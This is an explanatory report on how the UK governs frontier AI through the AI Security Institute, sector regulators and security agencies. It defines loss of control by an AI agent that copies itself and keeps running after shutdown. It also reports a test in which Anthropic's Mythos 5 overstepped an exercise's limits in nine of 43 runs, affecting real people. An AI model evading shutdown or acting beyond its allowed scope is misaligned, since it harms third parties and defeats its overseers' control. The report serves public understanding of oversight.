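# How the UK Oversees Frontier and Autonomous AI: The AI Security Institute and the Bodies Around It

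## How the UK divides responsibility for AI

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence and no single AI regulator, and several kinds of public body share the work. The AI Security Institute (AISI, or the Institute), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research body inside central government. It tests the most advanced models, but no law requires companies to let it do so. Regulators of finance, personal data, transport and other fields apply existing laws to AI. The cyber and intelligence agencies look for threats and advise on defence. Ministers set policy for all of these bodies, and in July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, closed the department that had produced most of that policy.

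### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-6.2 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, was an example in December 2026. The term is awkward to write into law because an unchanged model can drop out of the category when better ones appear.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. A user might ask an agent to arrange a business trip, and it would search for flights, compare hotels, fill in the booking forms and pay. A chatbot that only suggests an itinerary leaves those steps to the user.

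Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and its operators cannot readily correct or stop it. One example would be an agent that copied itself to a server unknown to its operators and kept working there after they shut down the original. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems that "evade human oversight". In *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, a written answer to Parliament in March, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), noted that many experts take the possibility seriously.

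An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run or alter it, and nobody can recall it. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. A government that wants a closed model switched off can approach the developer or its partners, because the model runs only on computers they control. It loses that option within months of each advance, when open-weight models reach similar capabilities. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) concluded that Britain cannot be "an isolated island".

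### Existing law and the point of use

In March 2023 the Conservative government of the day set out its approach in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A white paper states policy and has no legal force. This one proposed no new regulator and no AI statute. It left AI to the existing regulators and gave them five principles to apply, each in its own sector:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand attack throughout its life.
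- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when an organisation uses AI and, to a suitable degree, how the system reaches its results.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: identifiable people should oversee the system and answer for it.
- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to dispute it.

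A bank might use a model to decide who gets a loan. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, can ask whether the bank treats its customers properly. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can ask how the bank uses personal data and whether a refused applicant can challenge the decision. Both regulators question the bank, whoever trained the model. Ministers call this approach regulation at the point of use.

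The principles gave neither regulator any new power. A regulator can enforce a principle only as far as its existing Act allows. In 2023 the government chose not to put the principles into law at first, though it expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have regard to them.

The Labour governments since 2024 have kept this approach. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the Institute would get statutory powers, the minister defended the existing arrangement, arguing that sector regulators were "best placed" to oversee most AI where organisations put it to use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (Narayan, 2026), an answer of 28 April, applied the same rule to "the vast majority of AI systems" because AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications. The reasoning is sound up to a point. The same model may draft a school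 newsletter and sort hospital referrals, and a health regulator is better placed than a central AI office to judge the second use.

It works less well for dangers that exist before anyone uses a model in a sector. Frontier AI makes up much of what falls outside "the vast majority". A model that can break into computer networks can do so as soon as its training ends. A criminal who uses it against a hospital has no licence for a regulator to withdraw, and an agent that escapes its developer's control may have no user at all.

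The government agreed in January 2025 that the UK needed AI-specific legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), but the promised bill had not become law by December 2026. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (September 2026) describes a framework made up of data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety law, and quotes a government spokesperson: "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". A week later, Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

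In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He argued that a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive, mainly because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His argument concerns Britain's bargaining power, so it does little to show that sector regulators can handle frontier AI alone.

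Reynolds's position and the October promise are compatible if the promised legislation applies to the organisations that use AI or suffer from its failures. The October measures suggested this approach, as the government promised to consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI risks, including loss of control.

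### What each kind of body can do

The Institute is a research body whose role, according to Narayan's April answer, is "to build an evidence base" on AI risks for the government. It also suggests safeguards to the companies whose models it tests. If a company ignores the advice, the Institute can tell ministers or publish its findings, but it cannot fine the company or block a release.

Parliament gives each regulator powers over particular people or firms. Depending on its Act, a regulator may license businesses, demand documents, carry out inspections and impose penalties, and firms can challenge its decisions before a court or tribunal. It can use these powers only within its remit. The FCA, for example, can act against a bank whose AI system mistreats customers, but it has no general authority over the laboratory that built the system.

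Security agencies collect intelligence and defend the country against hostile states, criminals and other threats. The main one for AI is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A February 2025 ministerial statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), describes the NCSC as the "national technical authority for cyber-security, including AI". "Authority" here means expertise, as the NCSC issues guidance and helps victims of attacks while regulators enforce the cyber security rules. The same statement committed the Institute to building on the NCSC's expertise and working with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It also announced a team within the Institute to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office.

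A rule's force depends on its legal form as well as the body behind it. An Act of Parliament is primary legislation. It can create a regulator, set out offences and penalties, or give ministers powers. A bill becomes an Act only when Parliament has passed it and the monarch has assented. Secondary legislation is made up of detailed rules that ministers make under powers an Act gives them. Parliament can usually accept or reject these rules but not amend them, so they pass faster and receive less scrutiny. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS regime), which set cyber security duties for essential services and some digital services, are secondary legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would rewrite these regulations and let ministers amend them further.

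A voluntary commitment is a promise not backed by statute, such as a developer's agreement to let the Institute test a model before release. Such an agreement can be made in days and can cover matters that legislators did not foresee. The company can withdraw without breaking the law, though it would risk its standing with the government.

### The July 2026 reorganisation

From 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for most of the national government's technology work, including AI policy, cyber policy and the Institute. Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, after Labour's leadership election and Keir Starmer's resignation, and broke up DSIT within days. The UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page lists three departments that took over its responsibilities: the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister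 and co-ordinates the government; the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST); and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

The Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigns "AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute" to that department. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) placed the Institute more specifically in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that brings together 10 Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The unit also includes a new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports to the prime minister. The Taskforce reports to Narayan, who now attends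 Cabinet, and to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant.

Cyber policy went to DCMS. The fact sheet does not mention this move, but the UK government's page on the cyber minister, Liz Lloyd (*Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE*), lists national and government cyber security among her DCMS duties. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) noted that the change separated AI security work from the cyber brief for the first time. The NCSC stayed within GCHQ.

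Sources differ on which department is responsible for AI policy. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that the government first announced, on 21 July, that AI policy would move to the Cabinet Office along with the Institute. But the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, which sets out the AI minister's duties, lists "AI policy" under BIST and "AI Strategy", the Taskforce and the Institute under the Cabinet Office. Narayan holds posts in both departments, so one minister covers the whole field, but the division between strategy and policy remains unclear in practice. He wrote his September letter on AI regulation from the Cabinet Office and addressed it to the committee that scrutinises BIST. In December, Reynolds, the head of BIST, ruled out a frontier AI law.

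The Institute's own website has added to the confusion. In December 2026 its home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT, as did the footer beneath its directors' open letter of 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). DSIT no longer exists, and the Institute's official business has come from the Cabinet Office since the summer, including the announcement *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung also became security adviser to the Taskforce, which links the two bodies.

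Critics of the break-up feared that related work would become disconnected. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned of "fragmenting these vital policy areas". *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported in August that she was still waiting for ministers to confirm which teams would go where. The Institute for Government, a think tank, judged that DSIT "made sense" because it had brought related policy areas together. Speaking for the government, Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords that science and technology should not be "an isolated issue" and belonged across Whitehall, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*.

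The move had the obvious advantage of placing the Institute beside the prime minister's own staff. The disadvantage is that questions about both AI and cyber security are now divided between departments. An attack on a water company by an AI agent, for example, would concern the Institute in the Cabinet Office, the NCSC under the Foreign Secretary and the cyber minister in DCMS. The Cabinet Office, the Institute, the NCSC and DCMS all put their names to the October announcement on such incidents. They can evidently work together on a planned announcement, but they would have far less time during an incident.

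Some regulators also changed sponsor, the department that handles their funding and relations with government. DSIT had sponsored the Information Commissioner, and Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported after the closure that the new sponsor was not yet known. The table gives the position of the main bodies in early December 2026, including MI5 and MI6 (the domestic and foreign intelligence services) and Ofgem (the energy regulator).

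| Body | Parent department or responsible minister | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | No statute; tests models by agreement |
| AI Taskforce | Cabinet Office | No statute |
| GCHQ | Foreign Secretary | Intelligence Services Act 1994 |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Part of GCHQ | No Act of its own; acts under GCHQ's |
| MI6 | Foreign Secretary | Intelligence Services Act 1994 |
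| MI5 | Home Secretary | Security Service Act 1989 |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Treasury; independent in its decisions | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 |
| Information Commissioner | DSIT until July 2026; successor not known at the closure | Data Protection Act 2018 |
| Cyber regulators of essential services, such as Ofgem | Varies by sector | NIS Regulations 2018 |
| Department for Transport, for self-driving vehicles | Transport Secretary | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |

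## The AI Security Institute: status, remit and resources

### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million of initial funding. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Ministers wanted the Taskforce to build British capability in these models, find uses for them in public services and make them safe. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Star, the Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them".

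In September 2023 the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. It now focused on the most capable models and their potential risks, and was hiring researchers to test them. Two months later, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Institute continued the safety research, while DSIT's policy teams kept the work on British capability and public sector uses.

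The remit appeared in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper presented to Parliament that month. The Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test advanced systems, carry out basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The department expected the first tests to cover four areas:

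- Dual-use capabilities: how far a model could help someone commit cyber crime, make biological or chemical weapons, or run a disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts: psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy.
- System safety and security: whether a determined attacker could break a model's safeguards or steal the model itself.
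- Loss of control: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene.

Part of the case for doing this inside government was that a proper test of whether a model helps with weapons requires very sensitive knowledge, which the department argued only governments could use. The department also pointed out that most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results. The Institute also hosted the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

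### The 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, announced the institute's current name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported "a degree of controversy" over signs that the government was losing interest in safety.

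The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to risks with security implications. Ministers gave the examples of using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The new criminal misuse team would look for ways to stop abusers from generating images of children. The Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

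Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Onwurah, the science committee's chair. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an organisation. Other parts of DSIT would continue to handle bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance (methods for checking that a system does what its supplier promises). He had also "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Loss of control stayed within the remit, since Kyle cited Bengio's report that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

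Kyle said at the launch that the Institute's work "won't change", and his written statement to Parliament said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

The 2023 paper contradicts them on one point. It included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in the societal area, one of four areas for testing, and the department had suggested that the Institute might develop techniques to find bias in training data. But the paper was a plan, and it does not show how much work on bias the Institute did. When the Institute was renamed, ministers dropped discrimination but kept other parts of the societal area, including manipulation. In 2025 the Institute published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and its research areas in 2026 still included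 AI's influence on people.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the renaming as broadening the mandate to cover AI-enabled cyber threats and other hostile uses. Its database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), also misdates the change to January 2025. Cyber crime was already on the 2023 list. The criminal misuse team did extend the Institute's work, but the formal remit as a whole became narrower.

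Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected on different grounds. She saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of frontier AI. She argued that these models have security weaknesses and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data they were trained on. She feared that superficial testing in the name of security would give such systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

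The government's assurance that the work had not changed does not address Khlaaf's point about independence. On the day it renamed the Institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services and the wider economy. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, but both that unit and the Institute worked for ministers who wanted Anthropic's co-operation. Khlaaf's argument concerns the incentives this arrangement creates, and she gave no example of a test that commercial interests had softened.

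Some of the trade press also thought security was displacing safety. When a GCHQ official took over as interim director in autumn 2025, MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* called the appointment a step "away from safety". The research programme gives that view little support. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that do not) as research subjects, along with cyber misuse.

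### Legal position

Ministers set up the Institute as part of a government department. No Act of Parliament created it or defines its duties, and it has no separate legal personality. Ministers can generally arrange their departments as they like, provided that Parliament votes the money, so they can rename the Institute, redirect it, merge it with something else or close it without a new law. The Information Commissioner and the Financial Conduct Authority have more protection, because a government would have to change the law to abolish either.

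Ministers have used this freedom. Kyle announced the new name and the narrower remit at a conference in Germany, and Parliament received his written statement after its February recess. He needed neither regulations nor a consultation to instruct the Institute to test models from every country. Burnham did not need a new law to move the Institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The Institute's officials can argue against an unwelcome instruction, but they have no Act to cite in resisting it, as a statutory body would.

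The arrangement also lets the Institute change its work quickly. AI capabilities shift within months, and duties fixed by statute in 2023 might by now have tied researchers to outdated questions. But reorganisation can be expensive even when it needs no vote. Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, estimates that such changes can cost up to hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, new IT and the alignment of salaries.

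In the 2023 paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated that the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It added that the Institute would not declare any system "safe", since tests may miss capabilities and cannot guarantee that safeguards work, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. A developer therefore cannot treat a completed test as official approval. No official has the job of deciding whether a frontier model is fit for release. Labour promised in 2024 to put the Institute on a statutory footing, but had not done so by early December 2026.

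### Leadership

Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the Taskforce before he chaired the Institute. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported in May 2026 that its value could soon reach $900 billion.

The Institute has had three directors. The first was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, a post that included responsibility for the Institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, succeeded him as head of the Institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his arrival would strengthen links with the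 intelligence agencies. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete replaced him.

De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work of setting up the Institute in that role, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Earlier, he had advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove, run the digital side of the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit, and founded a company that helped households with their energy bills. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he returned to government in March as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. That Labour appointed someone so close to its opponents suggests that the Institute has support in both main parties.

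Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to the UK government's page *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety at the original Taskforce and later ran the Institute's research unit. Before that, he worked on the Covid-19 response and the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees. The page still lists him as chief strategy officer, although the Institute described both men as "Directors" when it published their letter to the prime minister on its website on 30 November.

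The senior scientific staff were also changing. The Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, who had helped to build the Institute's technical research, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September, when she became vice-chair. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist as recently as June, but by November the Institute was describing him as its former chief scientist. The Institute also invited expressions of interest in the job of research director in its October list of vacancies. De Zoete and Burnikell had known the organisation since its first year, but they took charge as several of the people who had shaped its science were leaving or stepping back.

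### Staff, pay and recruitment

Published staff figures are approximate and cover different groups. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026. In June the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total must have been higher than The Star's figure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over about two years, in a biographical note about someone who was on the Institute's strategy staff.

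The AI Security Institute pays technical staff more than is usual in the civil service but less than the AI industry does. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement online in August 2026, lists five pay levels. Each combines a base salary with a "technical allowance", which lets the Institute pay specialists more than the ordinary scale permits. The advertised role falls outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data jobs.

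| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The split reduces employer pension contributions, which are 28.97% of base salary rather than of total pay. At level 7, this comes to about £21,600 a year, whereas the same percentage of total pay would be about £42,000. Pay is capped at £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders, and The Star found that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some called their time at the Institute a "tour of duty", which implies they mean to leave. Recruiting this way can attract very good people for a few years, but the Institute must keep replacing them.

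The Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Candidates for other posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, then have two to four interviews.

Security vetting limits the benefit of hiring worldwide. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and basic clearance, and some roles require more. A counter-terrorist check, strongly preferred in the August advertisement, and security clearance, the next level up, each usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed vetting, the level for the most sensitive material, usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco can start testing models fairly soon but may have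 to wait years to see intelligence relevant to the results. This will matter more if the Institute works more closely with the security agencies.

### Money

In mid-2026, the Institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. That is consistent with the government's June 2025 Spending Review, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported had allotted it £240 million. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the allotment is between £60 million and £80 million a year. The Institute also shares publicly funded computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, to which it has priority access, and can give outside researchers more than £15 million in grants.

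The Institute is very well funded for a government AI safety body. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star, roughly a ninth of the Institute's annual funding.

More money came with the Budget of 28 October 2026. Ministers were under pressure at the time because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted. Four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out the security measures. The Institute's share was an additional £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The other security items were:

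- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million was for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and the wider economy.
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to improve cyber defence.

Together with the Institute's money, these come to £415 million. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) counts more than £700 million for AI across the whole Budget, including support for British technology firms. Less than a fifth of that was for the Institute, but its £120 million equals almost two years of its funding at the mid-2026 rate. The £360 million of government backing that The Star reported in May is a separate figure. It happens to equal the Spending Review allotment plus the new £120 million, but was published five months before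 the Budget.

The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from the Institute, so the credits do not pay for testing those companies' products. But they give the government more to lose if it falls out with either company, which was Khlaaf's concern in 2025.

### Accountability to Parliament

The Institute has no statutory duty to send Parliament an annual report, as regulators usually do, and MPs depend on ministers to answer for it. In his February 2025 letter Kyle promised to "continue to update both Houses" on its work, but this did not bind his successors. He left the post in September 2025, and his department closed in July 2026.

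Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine government departments, can question officials directly. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the Institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. In a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. He wrote that when the Institute did reply, it proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. "This was not a trivial request," he said, because the committee needed the evidence to finish its inquiry. He asked for a date in a sitting week and a response by 15 September.

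The delay coincided with the abolition of DSIT and a change of director, which may explain some of it. This was also a single episode, and the committee had asked for a meeting rather than issued a formal summons. But the complaint shows how little MPs can do. Under long-standing government guidance, civil servants who appear before a committee speak on behalf of ministers, and ministers decide which officials attend. Byrne copied his letter to Narayan, who had the authority to tell the Institute to co-operate.

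The July reorganisation also made it less clear which committee should oversee the Institute. Onwurah's science committee had followed it while DSIT existed. Byrne's committee covers the business department, where Narayan holds one of his two posts, while the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee has traditionally examined the Cabinet Office, where the Institute now sits. None of them routinely sees classified material, and The Star reported that the Institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Parliament dealt with the same problem at GCHQ by creating the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members have statutory powers to examine secret work, but no Act gives any committee that role for the Institute.

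## How the Institute gets access to unreleased models

The Institute can carry out a pre-deployment evaluation (a test of a model's capabilities and safeguards before release) only if a company chooses to offer the model. By April 2026 it had worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies to test more than 30 models, according to parliamentary information cited in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *英国将加强网络防御，AI国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度* (2026). Five months later the White House asked two of those companies to hold back their newest models.

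### From the developer to the testers

The Institute generally learns from the developer when a model will finish training and when the company hopes to launch it. The two then agree on which version the testers will get, how long they will have it, and what they may publish. If training runs late or the company brings the launch forward, the testers may have little time, and no rule guarantees them a minimum.

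The model normally stays on the developer's computers. The Institute's staff send it tasks over a network and record the results. They do not need a copy of the trained parameters, so the developer keeps control of them and can end access at any time.

The version of a model that testers get limits what they can learn. A model on general release has safeguards. It may refuse to write malicious code, and separate filters may block the request. Testers can't learn from a refusal whether the model could have written the code, so the Institute needs a version without safeguards to measure its full ability. The Institute had such a version of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model ran without the cyber safeguards the company puts on its general-release models. The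 testers asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and ran the exercise 43 times.

To test the safeguards themselves, the Institute needs the complete system and, ideally, inside information on how the filters work. In 2025, OpenAI let the Institute's testers use versions of a model that refused less, and let them read the reasoning of the internal monitor that checked for misuse.

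For developers, an unreleased model's abilities and launch date are commercially sensitive. The Institute withholds some of its test questions because a developer could train a model to pass them, and some of its work on weapons draws on classified knowledge.

The findings go to the developer, which may still have time to fix a fault before launch, and to the ministers and agencies that need them. The public learns much less. Developers often summarise the Institute's work in the system card, a technical document published with a new model, and the Institute publishes some reports of its own, which can embarrass the developer. On 4 August 2026 the Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic published its own investigation in October, on the same day as another Institute report.

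The developer can then fix the fault, postpone the launch or release the model unchanged. In an October Cabinet Office press release, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no power to enforce this.

### The Bletchley and Seoul undertakings

The practice goes back to the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China, recognised the risks of frontier AI in the Bletchley Declaration, but the declaration did not ask any company to submit a model. The next day, Sunak issued a separate statement as the summit's chair, in which a smaller group of governments, without China, backed co-operation with companies on testing new models before and after release. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

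Sunak presented this as a landmark agreement to test models before their release. But the statement did not specify which models it covered, how early companies should share them or which version testers should get, and it set no consequences for companies that refused.

Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, their main promises were to assess the risks of their models at every stage of development and use, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable. They also promised to explain how they would stay below these thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough.

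The Seoul text is stricter than the Bletchley statement about what a company must do internally, but weaker on outside testing. Each company sets its own thresholds and should take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", from bodies such as independent testers, its "home government" (that of the country where it has its headquarters) and others which that government considers suitable. An American developer could therefore keep the commitment by showing its model to US officials, and the wording gives the US government a say in whether British officials see it. Few people seem to have worried about this in 2024, when the two governments worked closely on testing.

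Bengio, the chair of the international scientific report on AI risks, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Agreements with individual developers

The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with individual companies. These record what both sides intend to do but are not legally binding.

Anthropic's February 2025 memorandum is mostly about public services, but the company also agreed in it to work with the Institute on research into capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's July 2025 memorandum covers possible investment in British computing infrastructure and includes a promise to share technical information with the Institute. Google DeepMind made a more specific research agreement with the Institute in December 2025. It covers shared access to the company's own models and data, and joint work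 on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

These texts help the Institute's researchers and show that the companies want good relations with the government. None commits a company to submit every new frontier model before release or sets a minimum testing period. They also contain little about internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. A company could rely on a powerful model in its own research for months before the question of a pre-release test came up.

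The US government's agreements were more explicit from the start. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after public release.

### The 2024 dispute

By spring 2024 the Bletchley undertaking appeared not to be working. Politico reported that the Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. In May the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned", and that if the reports were true, the lack of access would undermine the Institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust.

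The committee had no list of refusals and, with a general election weeks away, asked the next government to provide one. According to Computer Weekly, it wanted ministers to say which models the Institute had tested before release, what the tests involved, what they found, and whether any developers had made changes as a result or declined to. For models the Institute could not get, the committee wanted ministers to explain why, name any company that had refused, and give its justification.

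Rowe's *MPs on AI* quotes Greg Clark, the committee's chair, describing Bletchley as "an agreement that developers would submit new models". The committee's report more carefully called it "the reported agreement". A company could fairly have answered that it had agreed to co-operate on testing, not to hand over every model. A voluntary promise this vague is hard to break, and naming and shaming works only if the public can see that a company has broken its promise.

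Access soon improved, at least from Anthropic, which gave the Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, before the model's launch. Whatever caused the earlier delays, the Institute was only months old at the time and had to persuade companies that it could test a valuable model competently and keep it secure.

### Joint testing and the international network

The Institute shared its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart under a memorandum the two governments had signed in April 2024. The memorandum provided for common testing methods, staff exchanges and at least one joint exercise. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Joint testing reduces duplicated work for developers, and it made the American government, the one with real power over these companies, Britain's partner in the process.

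A wider network grew out of the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission. They compare testing methods and run the same tests in different languages to find out, for example, whether a safeguard that works in English fails in Japanese. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety institutes" from the name.

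*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a Tech Policy Press article by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), reports that 10 other countries have bodies like the Institute, many of which had British help. It also says that several, including the American one, use Inspect, the Institute's free software for running tests. The network therefore spreads British methods widely, but it doesn't give any member a right to see a model that a company has shown to another member.

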